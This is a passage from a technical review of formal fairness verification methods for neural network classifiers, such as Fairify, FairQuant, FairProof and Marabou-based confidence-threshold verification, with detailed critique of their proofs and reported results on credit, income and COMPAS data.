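Because a single counterexample does not show how widespread a problem is, Khedr and Shoukry divided the input space into parts, one for each combination of categorical values, and reported the percentage of parts without a counterexample. On Adult, they compared this global percentage with a local one, found by searching only around the people in the training data. With tolerances from 0.02 to 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, the local percentage was between 81% and 100%, and the global percentage was between 6% and 66%.

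Khedr and Shoukry rightly conclude that a local check can miss counterexamples far from the training data, but the low global figures also follow from the definition. Each part fixes the categorical features and, unless the query restricts them, lets age, working hours and the other numerical features range freely. The walk from an income of 400 to one of 300 in small steps is then possible inside each part, so a part passes only if the network gives everyone in it the same answer. An ordinary income classifier should fail that test in most parts, regardless of how it uses gender.

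The global figures also rise and then fall as the tolerance grows, from 6.56% at 0.02 to 65.98% at 0.03 and back to 6.40% at 0.05. One network could not produce this pattern on fixed parts, because every pair within 0.02 is also within 0.03. The rows presumably come from different networks, and they can't be used to judge how fairness changes with the tolerance.

### Splitting the space and pruning the network

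Biswas and Rajan (2022) wanted to verify networks that practitioners had already trained. For *Fairify*, they collected 25 such networks, nine from earlier research and 16 from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share models and datasets. The networks have between 10 and 318 neurons and were trained on the Bank Marketing, German Credit and Adult datasets.

Biswas and Rajan first encoded the problem as two copies of the network plus the conditions for a counterexample, and gave it directly to Z3, a general-purpose logic solver. Z3 reached an answer for only one network within the 30-hour limit. Splitting the input space into pieces did not help by itself, because each piece still involved the whole network.

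Fairify also shrinks the network. It first splits each wide feature into ranges, such as ages 80 to 89, which divides the input space into 16,000 boxes for Adult, 510 for Bank Marketing and 201 for German Credit. Within a small box, many neurons never switch on. To find them, Fairify calculates the highest value that each neuron's input can reach, by multiplying positive weights by the upper bounds of the previous layer and negative weights by the lower bounds. If that value is zero or less, the neuron always outputs zero, so Fairify can delete it without changing the network's output for any input in the box. If the calculation is inconclusive, Fairify uses Z3 to check that neuron alone.

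Fairify then gives the solver two copies of the pruned network and 100 seconds per box. It leaves out the final sigmoid because a score crosses one half exactly where the sigmoid's input crosses zero, so the solver only has to look for one positive and one negative value.

If the solver runs out of time, Fairify prunes more neurons. It runs the network on 1,000 simulated inputs and deletes neurons that were never active and whose values were small compared with those of the active neurons. This can change the network's outputs, so any result applies only to the pruned copy. Biswas and Rajan suggest a developer could deploy the verified copies in place of the original, and they saw no loss of accuracy. Fairify used this extra pruning in about 14% of cases and reached a result in about a fifth of those.

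With half an hour per network, Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of the 25 networks and reached no overall verdict on the other six. With an hour and smaller boxes, it found counterexamples for three of those six. It did not certify any network as a whole. Biswas and Rajan also tried two sets of queries in which one non-sensitive feature could differ as well. Fairify found counterexamples for 21 networks in one set and 22 in the other, and reached no verdict on the rest.

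Some of these counterexamples describe unlikely people. One pair is two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race.

The results for individual boxes are more informative. One Bank Marketing network passed in 354 of its 510 boxes and had counterexamples in the other 156, and one German Credit network passed in 199 of 201. A developer could use these results to see where a network is unfair. But for ten of the twelve Adult networks, Fairify had examined fewer than 30 of the 16,000 boxes when time ran out.

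### Certifying a percentage of the input space

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024), presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, made the certified percentage the main result. The tool checks attribute-flip fairness without a logic solver. For each box of inputs, it calculates one range of outputs for men and another for women. It keeps these ranges as formulas in the input features for as long as it can, which makes them narrower than if it tracked only a minimum and maximum at every neuron.

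If both ranges lie on the same side of the cut-off, everyone in the box gets the same answer as their counterpart, and FairQuant certifies the box as fair. If they lie on opposite sides, the network treats everyone in the box unfairly. Otherwise the box is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which makes 30 pairs of a woman and a man with the same record. The network hires anyone whose output is above 0. Over the whole input space, FairQuant can only bound the output between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include 0, so it cannot decide whether the network treats every pair equally. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges narrow to 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.00 to 2.36 for men. Both are above 0, so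 the network hires everyone with those scores, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. Splitting the input space again certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, a further 20%. Among the remaining pairs, the network hires a woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same record.

FairQuant cuts each box along the feature that it estimates has the most influence on the output. It estimates influence by multiplying the width of the feature's range by the rate at which the output can change with that feature, averaged over the two groups. After 15 cuts, it starts testing up to ten random people in each box. If one of them gets a different answer from their counterpart, FairQuant stops cutting the box and leaves all of it undecided. Otherwise, it stops after 20 cuts, when a box covers about a millionth of the input space. The certified percentage is a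 lower bound, because many people in undecided boxes may get the same answer as their counterparts, and deeper cuts would certify some of them.

Kim and colleagues tested the 25 networks from Fairify and seven of their own, which they trained on COMPAS. The largest of these has 10,000 hidden neurons. They also ran Fairify on the same 32 networks and calculated its percentages from the boxes it certified.

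| Dataset | Networks | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 8 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 71 seconds |
| German Credit | 5 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 32 seconds |
| Adult | 12 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 8 minutes |
| COMPAS | 7 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 101 seconds |

Comparing percentages puts Fairify at a slight disadvantage because it wasn't designed to produce them. It stops analyzing a box at the first counterexample, so the rest of that box counts as undecided. The difference in speed is real, though. Fairify used its full half hour on most of the networks and ran out of memory on the two largest. According to Kim and colleagues, DeepGemini, which is also solver-based and builds on the network verifier Marabou, had handled networks with only up to about 250 hidden neurons.

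FairQuant left nothing undecided on COMPAS, even for the largest network. The COMPAS data have only six input features, compared with 13 to 20 in the other datasets, so 20 cuts can divide each feature much more finely. The number of features seems to affect FairQuant's results more than the number of neurons does.

FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks. None of them satisfies attribute-flip fairness everywhere.

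Kim and colleagues also tried α-β-CROWN, which they considered the best robustness verifier at the time. They gave it a product network with one copy for each group, and it found counterexamples within seconds. They still judged it ineffective for certifying fairness, because it stops at the first counterexample and gives no percentage. In a benchmark of 32 networks that all have counterexamples, it would return the same verdict for every network.

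A robustness verifier does even worse on a single copy of the network. Over the whole input space, it can succeed only if the network gives everyone the same output, whereas fairness requires only that each person get the same output as their own counterpart.

FairQuant's percentage gives every combination of features the same weight, so a box of 89-year-olds who work long hours counts as much as an equally large box of typical workers. Kim and colleagues point out that the calculation could use a real population distribution, but their published figures assume a uniform one. If a network is certified fair for 91% of the input space, the share of actual applicants it treats unfairly could be above 9% or far below it.

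### Certificates for one person

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate certificate for each applicant, who may care more about their own case than about a percentage of the input space. The certificate is a radius ε. As long as the non-sensitive features stay within that distance of the applicant's own, the network gives the same answer whatever the sensitive attribute is. This is the straight-line distance over all non-sensitive features together, so small differences in several features add up, whereas ε-κ-fairness gives each feature its own allowance.

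FairProof reduces this problem to robustness. If the sensitive attribute has the values a, b and c, FairProof first fixes it at a and computes how far the other features can move before the model's prediction changes. This is an ordinary robustness problem with one feature fewer. FairProof then does the same for b and c, and takes the smallest of the three distances.

The smallest distance is a valid fairness radius only if the network gives this applicant the same answer at a, b and c, so anyone who uses the method has to check that too. If a change of group alone reverses the decision, no radius is valid, however robust each answer is.

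FairProof adapts an algorithm called GeoCert to find each distance. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat faces, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input. GeoCert starts in the applicant's region and lists the region's faces by their distance from the applicant. It repeatedly takes the nearest face from the list and adds the faces of the region beyond it, stopping when the nearest face is part of the decision boundary. FairProof replaces the distance to a face with the distance to the infinite plane that contains it. The plane is never further away than the face, so the resulting radius may be too small but never too large.

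Yadav and colleagues accept this looser radius so that applicants can check it without seeing the network. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which binds it to one network for all applicants. It then gives each applicant a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the radius correctly from those weights. The only other thing the proof reveals about the network is how many walls the search visited.

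On German Credit, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average to generate and was 43.5 kilobytes in size. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of, for example, eight and two neurons. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be practical for very large networks. In tests on 100 people per dataset, the radii were larger for networks trained with more regularisation, which discourages overfitting.

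Such a radius is small for an applicant close to the decision boundary, so FairProof needs no threshold to exempt uncertain cases. But someone still has to decide how large a radius is enough.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2026) presents a MATLAB toolbox for verifying neural networks, which includes a more recent local verifier, FairNNV. FairNNV starts from a real person, flips the sensitive attribute and lets the non-sensitive features move by up to ε. It then calculates the set of outputs that the network can produce from all these inputs at once. If the whole set lies within the person's original class, FairNNV certifies that person.

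NNV3 represents such a set of inputs as a star set:

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Pα ≤ q

Here c is the centre of the set, each v is a direction in which the input may move, and the inequalities limit how far. If two features may each move by 0.05, there are two directions, and the inequalities keep both α's between −0.05 and 0.05. A layer that only multiplies and adds turns one star set exactly into another. A ReLU unit bends the set if its input is negative for some points in the set and positive for others. The toolbox can split the set where that input is zero and follow both pieces, or enclose the bent set in a slightly larger star and continue with that.

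Tumlin and colleagues tested two networks on Adult. The small one has hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and the medium one has a single hidden layer of 50. The table gives their Verified Fairness score, which is the share of sampled people whom FairNNV certified, and the average time per person. At ε = 0 only the sensitive attribute changes.

| ε | Small: certified | Small: seconds | Medium: certified | Medium: seconds |
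|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| 0.02 | 84% | 1.06 | 84% | 5.76 |
| 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 | 82% | 10.10 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 | 50% | 39.73 |
| 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

The score barely changes up to a tolerance of 0.02 and then falls steeply. The time rises throughout, by a factor of 7 for the small network and 137 for the medium one. A wider set of inputs leaves more ReLU units that could be either on or off, and each one complicates the calculation. The medium network has about twice as many units as the small one. Neither has more than 50 hidden neurons, so a minute and a half per person is already a lot for a network of that size.

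A person without a certificate may still be treated fairly. If the toolbox encloses a set in a larger one, the larger set can cross the decision boundary even though no real output does, and the verifier then cannot issue a certificate even though no counterexample exists. The published score does not separate these people from those who have a counterexample, so a score of 89% certified does not mean that the remaining 11% are treated unfairly.

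At larger tolerances there is a second reason. The small network's score falls from 89% at ε = 0 to 22% at ε = 0.10. If both figures describe the same sample, about two thirds of the people in it lose their certificates even though FairNNV has proved that changing the sensitive attribute alone never changes their answer. They lose them because the other features may now change too, and for someone near the decision boundary that alone can reverse the answer. The decline therefore mainly measures how many people are near the boundary, and it would happen even to a network that did not use gender.

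The confidence threshold in ε-κ-fairness exempts most or all of these people. FairNNV cannot distinguish uncertain decisions from confident ones, so both kinds of failure lower the same score.

FairNNV's 87% to 89% is not comparable with FairQuant's 19% to 91% on Adult, because the networks and the denominators differ. FairNNV reports a share of people from the dataset, while FairQuant reports a share of the input space by volume. A share of real people is easier to interpret, but it doesn't cover applicants outside the sample, and checking one of them would require a new run of the verifier.

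### Making the network pass

Since ordinary networks fail, several researchers have tried to produce networks that don't. Khedr and Shoukry added a training penalty based on an upper bound on how far two people's scores can differ. On Adult, with a positive tolerance on the numerical features, the certified share of parts rose from 6.4% to 100% and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.3%. On German Credit, the certified share rose from 8.6% to 95.1% and accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.0%. On Law School, the certified share reached only 51.9% and accuracy fell from 87.6% to 79.9%.

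The penalty should apply only to similar people, but to make it computable, Khedr and Shoukry drop that condition and limit the difference in score between any two people. They prove that a network is fair if this limit reaches zero, but such a network would also give everyone the same score. Khedr and Shoukry were aware of this danger and tracked how often each network gave a positive answer. On Law School, that rate fell from 21.5% to 9.1%. The fully certified Adult network may have a similar problem. If its parts cover the full range of the numerical features, it must ignore age and working hours and decide by the categorical features alone.

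Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, start with a network that is already fair and try to keep it fair during training. They give every weight a tiny random value, positive or negative, and use a fairness verifier such as Fairify to check the result. The check succeeded on all six datasets, taking from 2.3 minutes for German Credit to 38.1 minutes for Adult. These starting networks are easy to certify because they have not been trained yet. The one for Adult is 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everybody.

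Training then uses randomised response, a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents sometimes give a random answer so that no single answer reveals anything. Each time the network sees a person, it receives the true sensitive attribute with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise one of the other values at random, where k is the number of possible values. With two groups and γ = 0, the attribute is a coin toss. Before training, Zhang and Sun look for a γ at which the updates that could favour one group cancel out on average.

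In their main theorem, Zhang and Sun prove only that an updated network is "expected" to be fair, because the cancellation holds on average over the random draws. They also bound the probability of a large deviation. In a later proposition, they nevertheless call the trained network's fairness "guaranteed". They also assume that the starting network gives two counterparts exactly the same output, but a verifier such as Fairify establishes only that they get the same class. They report that their trained networks were accurate and fair in tests, and present the method as a way to avoid verification after training. Given these gaps, running a verifier after training would still be worthwhile.

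Zhang and Sun aim at attribute-flip fairness, which a developer can also guarantee, far more simply, by deleting the sensitive attribute.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that repairs a network after training. ProF takes a set of people whom the network treats unfairly and defines a neighbourhood around each of them. Within it, the sensitive attribute may change and, if the user wishes, the other features may move within tolerances. The repaired network must give a single answer throughout each neighbourhood.

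ProF first adjusts all layers except the last. For each neighbourhood, it calculates a box that contains every combination of values the last hidden layer can produce, and it trains the network so that these boxes shrink. A small amount of the original training data helps to preserve accuracy. This step brings the final layer's inputs for similar people closer together, but it doesn't prove that the network is fair.

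The second step provides the proof. ProF searches for the smallest change to the final layer that puts all the outputs of each neighbourhood on one side of the cut-off. A solution always exists, because a final layer with all weights at zero produces the same output for everyone. Minimising the change steers the solver away from this all-zero solution.

The size of the change depends on how tightly ProF can bound the hidden values. In an example by Ma and colleagues, the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂. Each hidden value can reach 14, but their sum never exceeds 16, so the output never falls below −0.6. If both could reach 14 at once, the output would be −1.8. A repair that allows for this case has to reduce both weights from 0.1 to about 0.036 to keep the output from going negative, although 0.0625 would be enough. ProF instead bounds the hidden values with linear formulas in the input features,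 which capture part of the relationship between the two values. In the example, these formulas cap the sum at 19.6, which permits weights of 0.051.

The unknown weights multiply the unknown hidden values, and standard solvers for linear problems cannot handle such products. ProF uses duality, a result from linear programming, to restate the worst case over the hidden values so that the new weights appear only in linear terms. One yes-or-no variable per neighbourhood represents the side of the cut-off on which it should fall, and an off-the-shelf solver can then find the repair.

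The guarantee covers only the chosen people and their neighbourhoods, so a bank that repairs its network this way has only test results for its other applicants. In tests on four datasets, Ma and colleagues report a relative improvement in fairness of 95.93% on the full datasets and 93.16% on the entire input space, against 71.44% and 72.67% for the best earlier repair method. With several sensitive attributes, or with tolerances on the other features, the improvement was around 90%. The paper's introduction gives the two main figures as averages and its abstract gives them as maxima, so it is unclear how the typical network fared.

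## The first verifier with a confidence threshold: Athavale and colleagues, 2024

The verifiers in the previous section reject almost every ordinary network. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues avoided this by including the confidence threshold κ in the solver query. They present this as the first automated method for verifying global robustness and global fairness with such a threshold.

The main obstacle was softmax. Solvers for neural networks handle piecewise linear functions, but softmax contains exponentials. The method therefore replaces softmax with an approximation, and the strength of its certificates depends on how accurate that approximation is.

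### One query per class

The solver, Marabou, represents a network as constraints on variables. Each neuron has an input variable and an output variable. A linear equation connects the input to the previous layer, and a ReLU constraint connects the output to the input. Marabou also accepts maximums, absolute values and either-or conditions. To build the product network, Athavale and colleagues duplicate every variable and every constraint. A tolerance ε on a numerical feature becomes two linear inequalities, x − x′ ≤ ε and x′ − x ≤ ε.

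Marabou searches for values of the variables that satisfy all the constraints. It starts with a trial assignment and repairs violated constraints one at a time, using a variant of the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear problems. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. If the range shows that a ReLU's input can never be negative, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so Marabou can treat it as linear. Marabou is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks.

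The property holds if no pair of inputs meets the tolerances, has conf(x) > κ and gets two different classes. Marabou cannot express "different classes" directly, because it has no function that returns the position of the largest output. Athavale and colleagues therefore run a separate query for each class. Write sᵢ for the score of class i in the first copy of the network and s′ᵢ for its score in the second. Besides the tolerances, the query for class i contains three conditions:

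max(s₁, …, sₙ) > κ

max(s₁, …, sₙ) − sᵢ = 0

max(s′₁, …, s′ₙ) − s′ᵢ ≠ 0

In the query for class i, the first copy must confidently choose class i and the second must choose another class. For a loan classifier, one query searches for a confident approval with a rejected partner, and the other for a confident rejection with an approved partner. The second copy chooses another class when its highest score minus its score for class i is not equal to zero. Marabou has no "not equal" constraint either, so each query splits again, into "less than zero" and "greater than zero". Only "greater than zero" can produce a counterexample, because the highest score is never less than the score for class i. If every query returns "unsat", the property holds.

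### Replacing softmax with a sigmoid

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(zᵢ) turns it into a sigmoid:

softmax(z)ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(zᵢ − L))) = sigmoid(zᵢ − L)

Here L is the "log-sum-exp" of the other outputs, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. With two classes there is only one other output, so L equals that output and the sigmoid is exact. With more classes, L still contains exponentials.

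Athavale and colleagues replace L with the largest of the other outputs, M. There are n − 1 other outputs, so the sum of their exponentials is at least e^M and at most (n − 1)e^M. Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ L ≤ M + ln(n − 1)

L has a minus sign in the sigmoid, so its upper limit gives the lower limit on the score:

sigmoid(zᵢ − M − ln(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)ᵢ ≤ sigmoid(zᵢ − M)

Both the preprint and the conference version of the paper print + ln(n − 1) in the lower bound, which cannot be right. For three classes with outputs 3, 1 and 0, the true score of the leading class is 0.84. A minus sign gives bounds of 0.79 and 0.88, but the plus sign raises the lower bound to 0.94, above both the true score and the upper bound.

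The slip does no harm to the paper's error analysis, which uses the correct sign. Let m = e^(−(zᵢ − M)), which lies between 0 and 1 for the leading class. The upper bound is then 1/(1 + m) and the lower bound is 1/(1 + (n − 1)m). Subtracting one from the other gives

(n − 2)m / ((1 + m)(1 + (n − 1)m))

This is the expression in the paper's appendix. With the plus sign, the difference would be negative for three or more classes. Dividing top and bottom by m leaves n − 2 over 1/m + n + (n − 1)m, and that denominator is smallest when m = 1/√(n − 1). The largest possible gap between the bounds is therefore

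(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²

### Replacing the sigmoid with 35 straight segments

A sigmoid is a curve, so Athavale and colleagues approximate it with straight segments. They use the Remez algorithm, which adjusts an approximation until its largest error is as small as possible. With a permitted error δ of 0.005, it produces 35 segments covering inputs from about −5.3 to 5.3, where the sigmoid rises from 0.005 to 0.995.

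Marabou has no "if" statement with which to pick the right segment, but maximums and minimums can do the job. The left half of the sigmoid bends upwards, so the right segment there is always the highest one. The right half bends downwards, so the right segment is the lowest one. With only two segments in each half, the approximation is

left = min(max(0, q₁, q₂), 0.5)

right = max(min(1, q₃, q₄), 0.5)

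sigmoid ≈ left + right − 0.5

In the paper, the formula for the right half has 0.5 and 1 swapped, which would make that half equal 1 everywhere. This is presumably another misprint, since a verifier using that formula could not have produced the reported results.

To keep the approximate score below the true one, the formula subtracts δ from the result. A segment may also lie δ below the curve, so the straight segments can cost up to 2δ in all. The total error bound is

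b = (n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

To certify a threshold κ, the solver has to run at κ − b, because the approximation may understate an input's confidence by up to b. If the solver ran at κ, it might miss an input whose true confidence is above κ.

### Why the proof covers only a few classes

Athavale and colleagues' soundness theorem also requires the approximate confidence to exceed 0.5. An input with true confidence just above κ can have an approximate confidence as low as κ − b, so the theorem covers every input above κ only if κ is at least 0.5 + b.

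| Classes | Largest gap between the bounds | b, with δ = 0.005 | Lowest κ the theorem fully covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | none |

With ten classes, the required confidence threshold is above 1, so the theorem cannot give a guarantee that covers every input above a threshold. Athavale and colleagues say that their method handles only two to five outputs.

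The error also matters with far fewer than ten classes, because it produces false counterexamples. When the solver finds a pair at κ − b, the pair's true confidence can be anywhere from κ − b upwards. If it is below κ, the pair does not violate the property at κ. Running the pair through the real network will show this, but the solver has then neither proved nor refuted the property. For their 2026 paper, Athavale and colleagues reran the 2024 tool on a five-class network that sorts particles for CERN. At κ = 0.9, it reported a false counterexample in 1.3 seconds, while their newer tool proved that the network was robust at that threshold. They put the old tool's error for five classes at up to 0.40, although the formula gives 0.34.

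### A gap in the soundness proof

Soundness is the claim that matters most, because a certificate from an unsound verifier is worth little. Suppose the solver finds no violating pair in the approximate network above κ − b. Now take any permitted pair (x, x′) for which the real network is more than κ confident about x. The proof that they get the same class in the real network goes like this:

1. The approximate confidence about x is above κ − b, so the solver's result applies to this pair.
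2. The approximate network therefore gives x and x′ the same class.
3. The approximate and real networks agree about the class of x, and they agree about the class of x′.
4. So the real network also gives x and x′ the same class.

Step 3 relies on a result the paper calls class consistency: if the approximate confidence about an input exceeds one half, both networks choose the same class for it. This holds because the approximate score never exceeds the real one, so the chosen class has a real score above one half, and no other class can score as high.

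The theorem assumes an approximate confidence above one half for x but not for x′, yet the proof applies class consistency to x′. This gap matters because x′ is the input the classifier is likely to be unsure about. For example, a three-class network might give x′ scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and class consistency does not cover such an input.

The theorem can still be repaired almost entirely. The lead of class i is zᵢ − M, its output minus the largest of the other outputs. The winning class has a positive lead, and every other class has a negative one. The approximation uses the same rule to compute every class's score from its lead, and this rule never gives a larger lead a smaller score. So the class that wins in the real network also has the highest approximate score, whatever the confidence, unless the rule gives another class the same score despite its smaller lead.

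Ties can happen because the minimums and maximums may make the approximate sigmoid flat in places, at 0, 0.5 or 1. If x′ belongs to another class but class i ties with that class for the highest approximate score, the condition max(s′) − s′ᵢ ≠ 0 fails, and the solver misses a real counterexample.

With two classes, the leads are t and −t, so only a flat stretch around zero can produce a tie. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 there and the segments stay within 0.005 of the curve, so such a stretch reaches at most about 0.02 to either side. The solver could therefore miss a violation only if the network's two outputs for x′ differ by less than 0.02, which corresponds to a confidence below 0.505. Marabou itself may also miss violations that are close to a tie, because its linear constraints allow ≤, ≥ and = but no strict inequality, so "greater than zero" presumably becomes "at least some small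 number".

With three classes, the logarithm prevents ties at the point where the lead is zero. It shifts that point to −ln 2, about −0.69, where the sigmoid equals 1/3 and the approximation is rising. Ties would not appear there until the network had about 200 classes. But according to the paper's description of the implementation, the program omits the logarithm and applies the approximate sigmoid after subtracting the largest other output. If so, the three-class network has the same small blind spot as a two-class one.

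The missing logarithm, or one with the wrong sign, would not otherwise invalidate a certificate. Either change raises the approximate confidence, so the solver checks more inputs than necessary and returns more false counterexamples.

This argument also removes the need for an approximate confidence above one half. The limit of fewer than ten classes therefore comes from the published proof, and the method itself could handle more, though it would not be very useful. To certify κ = 0.9 for ten classes, the solver would have to rule out every violation with an approximate confidence above 0.39, including many that don't involve confident decisions.

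A cleaner fix would be to compare the raw outputs for x′. The class of x′ depends only on which output is largest, so the second copy of the network needs no softmax. This would remove half of the approximate sigmoids and the ties caused by the flat stretches.

### A simpler test for high confidence

The approximation is also more complicated than the task requires. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, faced the same problem while checking whether a slimmed-down network still gives the same answers as the original. They noticed that the solver only has to check whether the confidence exceeds a fixed threshold κ, so it doesn't have to compute the confidence itself.

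If class i has a score of at least κ, then

(1 − κ)e^(zᵢ) ≥ κ × (the sum of the other exponentials)

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms therefore gives, for every other class j,

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(κ / (1 − κ))

These inequalities are linear, so they involve no sigmoid or segments. For κ = 0.9, the winning output must be at least 2.2 above each of the others. Every input with a confidence of κ or more passes this test, so a proof that covers all passing inputs is sound.

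With two classes the test is exact. With more, it also admits some inputs below κ, because several moderate rivals can together pull the confidence down. The lowest true confidence that it admits is κ / (κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ)), which gives:

| Classes | κ = 0.9 | κ = 0.99 | κ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.961 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.917 | 0.991 |

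The advantage is greatest at high thresholds, which people are likely to want. For five classes and κ = 0.99, the 2024 method has to search down to an approximate confidence of 0.65, because it subtracts the same worst-case error at every threshold. That worst case occurs at low confidence, near a decision boundary. Teuber and colleagues prove that their largest error over all thresholds equals the 2024 bound without the 2δ, and that the error at threshold κ shrinks to zero as κ approaches 1. They also suggest that the 2024 analysis is looser than necessary because it combines the errors from the logarithm and the segments.

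### Four small networks and the smallest safe threshold

Athavale and colleagues tested their tool on one network for each of four datasets. The networks were 71% accurate on German Credit, 74% on COMPAS, 77% on Adult and 94% on Law School. The COMPAS network has three classes and the others have two. All have "up to 50 neurons", and the researchers report that adding neurons or layers did not improve accuracy. Their 2026 paper gives a lower maximum of 15 ReLU units. Its copy of the Law School network has four inputs and two hidden layers of four and three neurons.

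They tested robustness first. On German Credit, they tried tolerances ε from 0.001 to 1.0 and thresholds κ from 0.5 to 0.9. The solver found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 and proved the network robust for thresholds above 0.75, even at the larger tolerances. The time scale in the plots ends at 60 seconds per query.

They combined the verifier with a binary search to find the smallest safe threshold automatically. The search first tries κ = 0.5 and stops if the property holds. If not, it tries 0.75, the midpoint between 0.5 and 1. It then tries lower thresholds after a proof and higher ones after a counterexample, until the answer is accurate to 0.05. This works because raising κ only exempts more inputs, so a network that is robust at one threshold is robust at every higher one. For German Credit, the search returned 0.75 after 45 seconds. The true minimum could be slightly lower,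 since the counterexamples stop at about 0.7. For networks with more than two classes, false counterexamples could make the search return a threshold well above the true minimum.

The same threshold works for tolerances from 0.001 to 1.0, which is odd because a larger tolerance lets the second input move further from the first and so normally requires a higher κ. One possible explanation is that the network is hardly ever more than 75% confident about anyone, in which case the certificate is true but covers few applicants or none. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that a network with low confidence can pass this way, but they do not report how many inputs exceed the threshold.

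On Adult, Law School and COMPAS, the solver proved robustness for thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less per query. These results look better than the German Credit one, but they may reflect the networks more than the verifier. If a two-class network is robust at κ = 0.5, no continuous feature can affect its decision, except in near-ties, because one income can be changed into any other in small steps that each leave the decision the same. If the Adult result extends down to 0.5 or close to it, that network must depend almost entirely on categorical features, or give everyone the same answer. Its accuracy is consistent with this, since predicting a low income for everybody is already right about 75% of the time.

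The evidence is better for the Law School network. In the 2026 rerun by Athavale and colleagues, the old tool proved it robust at κ = 0.6 in about two seconds, with tolerances of 0.001 and 0.1 on features scaled from −1 to 1. They also found inputs for which the network's confidence is above the threshold, so the certificate applies to at least some inputs.

For COMPAS, which has three classes, the published theorem requires a κ of at least 0.68, so it does not cover thresholds from 0.5 up to 0.68. The argument from leads can cover them if the solver ran at κ − b.

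### The fairness results

Athavale and colleagues report six fairness queries, on two of the four networks:

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | κ | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | unsat (fair) | 10.2 seconds |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | unsat (fair) | 11.5 seconds |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | sat (unfair) | 7.4 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | sat (unfair) | 18.3 seconds |
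| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | sat (unfair) | 25.8 seconds |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | unsat (fair) | 171 minutes 15 seconds |

They add that COMPAS had counterexamples for gender at every threshold they tried. The last query took about 400 times as long as the one before it. The solver can return "sat" as soon as it finds one pair, but it must rule out every pair to return "unsat".

The paper does not state which tolerance ε these queries used. If ε was 0, they tested only attribute-flip fairness.

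The German Credit results strongly suggest that the gender query did not use the same tolerance as the robustness queries. At κ = 0.5, the property exempts only ties, so the joint property would imply robustness at the same tolerance. The solver found counterexamples to robustness at this threshold, so it would also have found one for the gender query if the tolerance had been the same, but it returned "unsat" for that query.

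So the fairness queries must have used a smaller tolerance than the robustness queries, and most likely none. The paper's informal explanation supports this, describing x′ as an input that "only differs with x in the value of the sensitive attribute". The table therefore appears to report attribute-flip fairness with a confidence threshold. The definition covers the joint property, and the tool could too, but the published experiments do not seem to test it.

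The threshold makes no difference in the German Credit case either. Except in near-ties, the network's decision does not depend on gender or age. That is unusual, since FairQuant found counterexamples in all five German Credit networks that Kim and colleagues tested.

Together, however, the two sets of German Credit results imply the joint property. Suppose the network is more than 75% confident about an applicant x, and x′ is a partner of the other gender whose features lie within the tolerances. We can get from x to x′ in two steps, through an intermediate person with the gender of x and the features of x′. The first step changes only the features, so the robustness proof at κ = 0.75 gives the intermediate person the same class as x. The second step changes only the gender. The fairness proof holds at κ = 0.5, which is effectively no threshold, so it covers the intermediate person even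 if the network is barely confident about them, unless they are in a near-tie. x′ therefore gets the same class as x. This means German Credit has the joint property at κ = 0.75 for both gender and age, at the tolerances for which the robustness proofs succeeded, although the paper does not draw this conclusion.

### COMPAS and ethnicity

COMPAS is the only network for which the fairness verdict changes with κ. Athavale and colleagues took a counterexample that Marabou had reported and ran it through the real network, with the exact softmax. The real confidence was 0.969. From this they draw three conclusions:

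- above 0.999, the network is certainly fair with respect to ethnicity;
- below 0.969, it is certainly unfair;
- between 0.969 and 0.999, the method cannot decide.

The evidence of unfairness is solid because it was checked on the real network, without the approximation. The network classifies two people of different ethnicities differently, and it is 96.9% confident about one of them. If they differ in nothing else, they also violate the joint property for every tolerance ε, because a difference of zero is within any tolerance. The classifier would fail even at a confidence threshold of 0.9, since 96.9% exceeds it.

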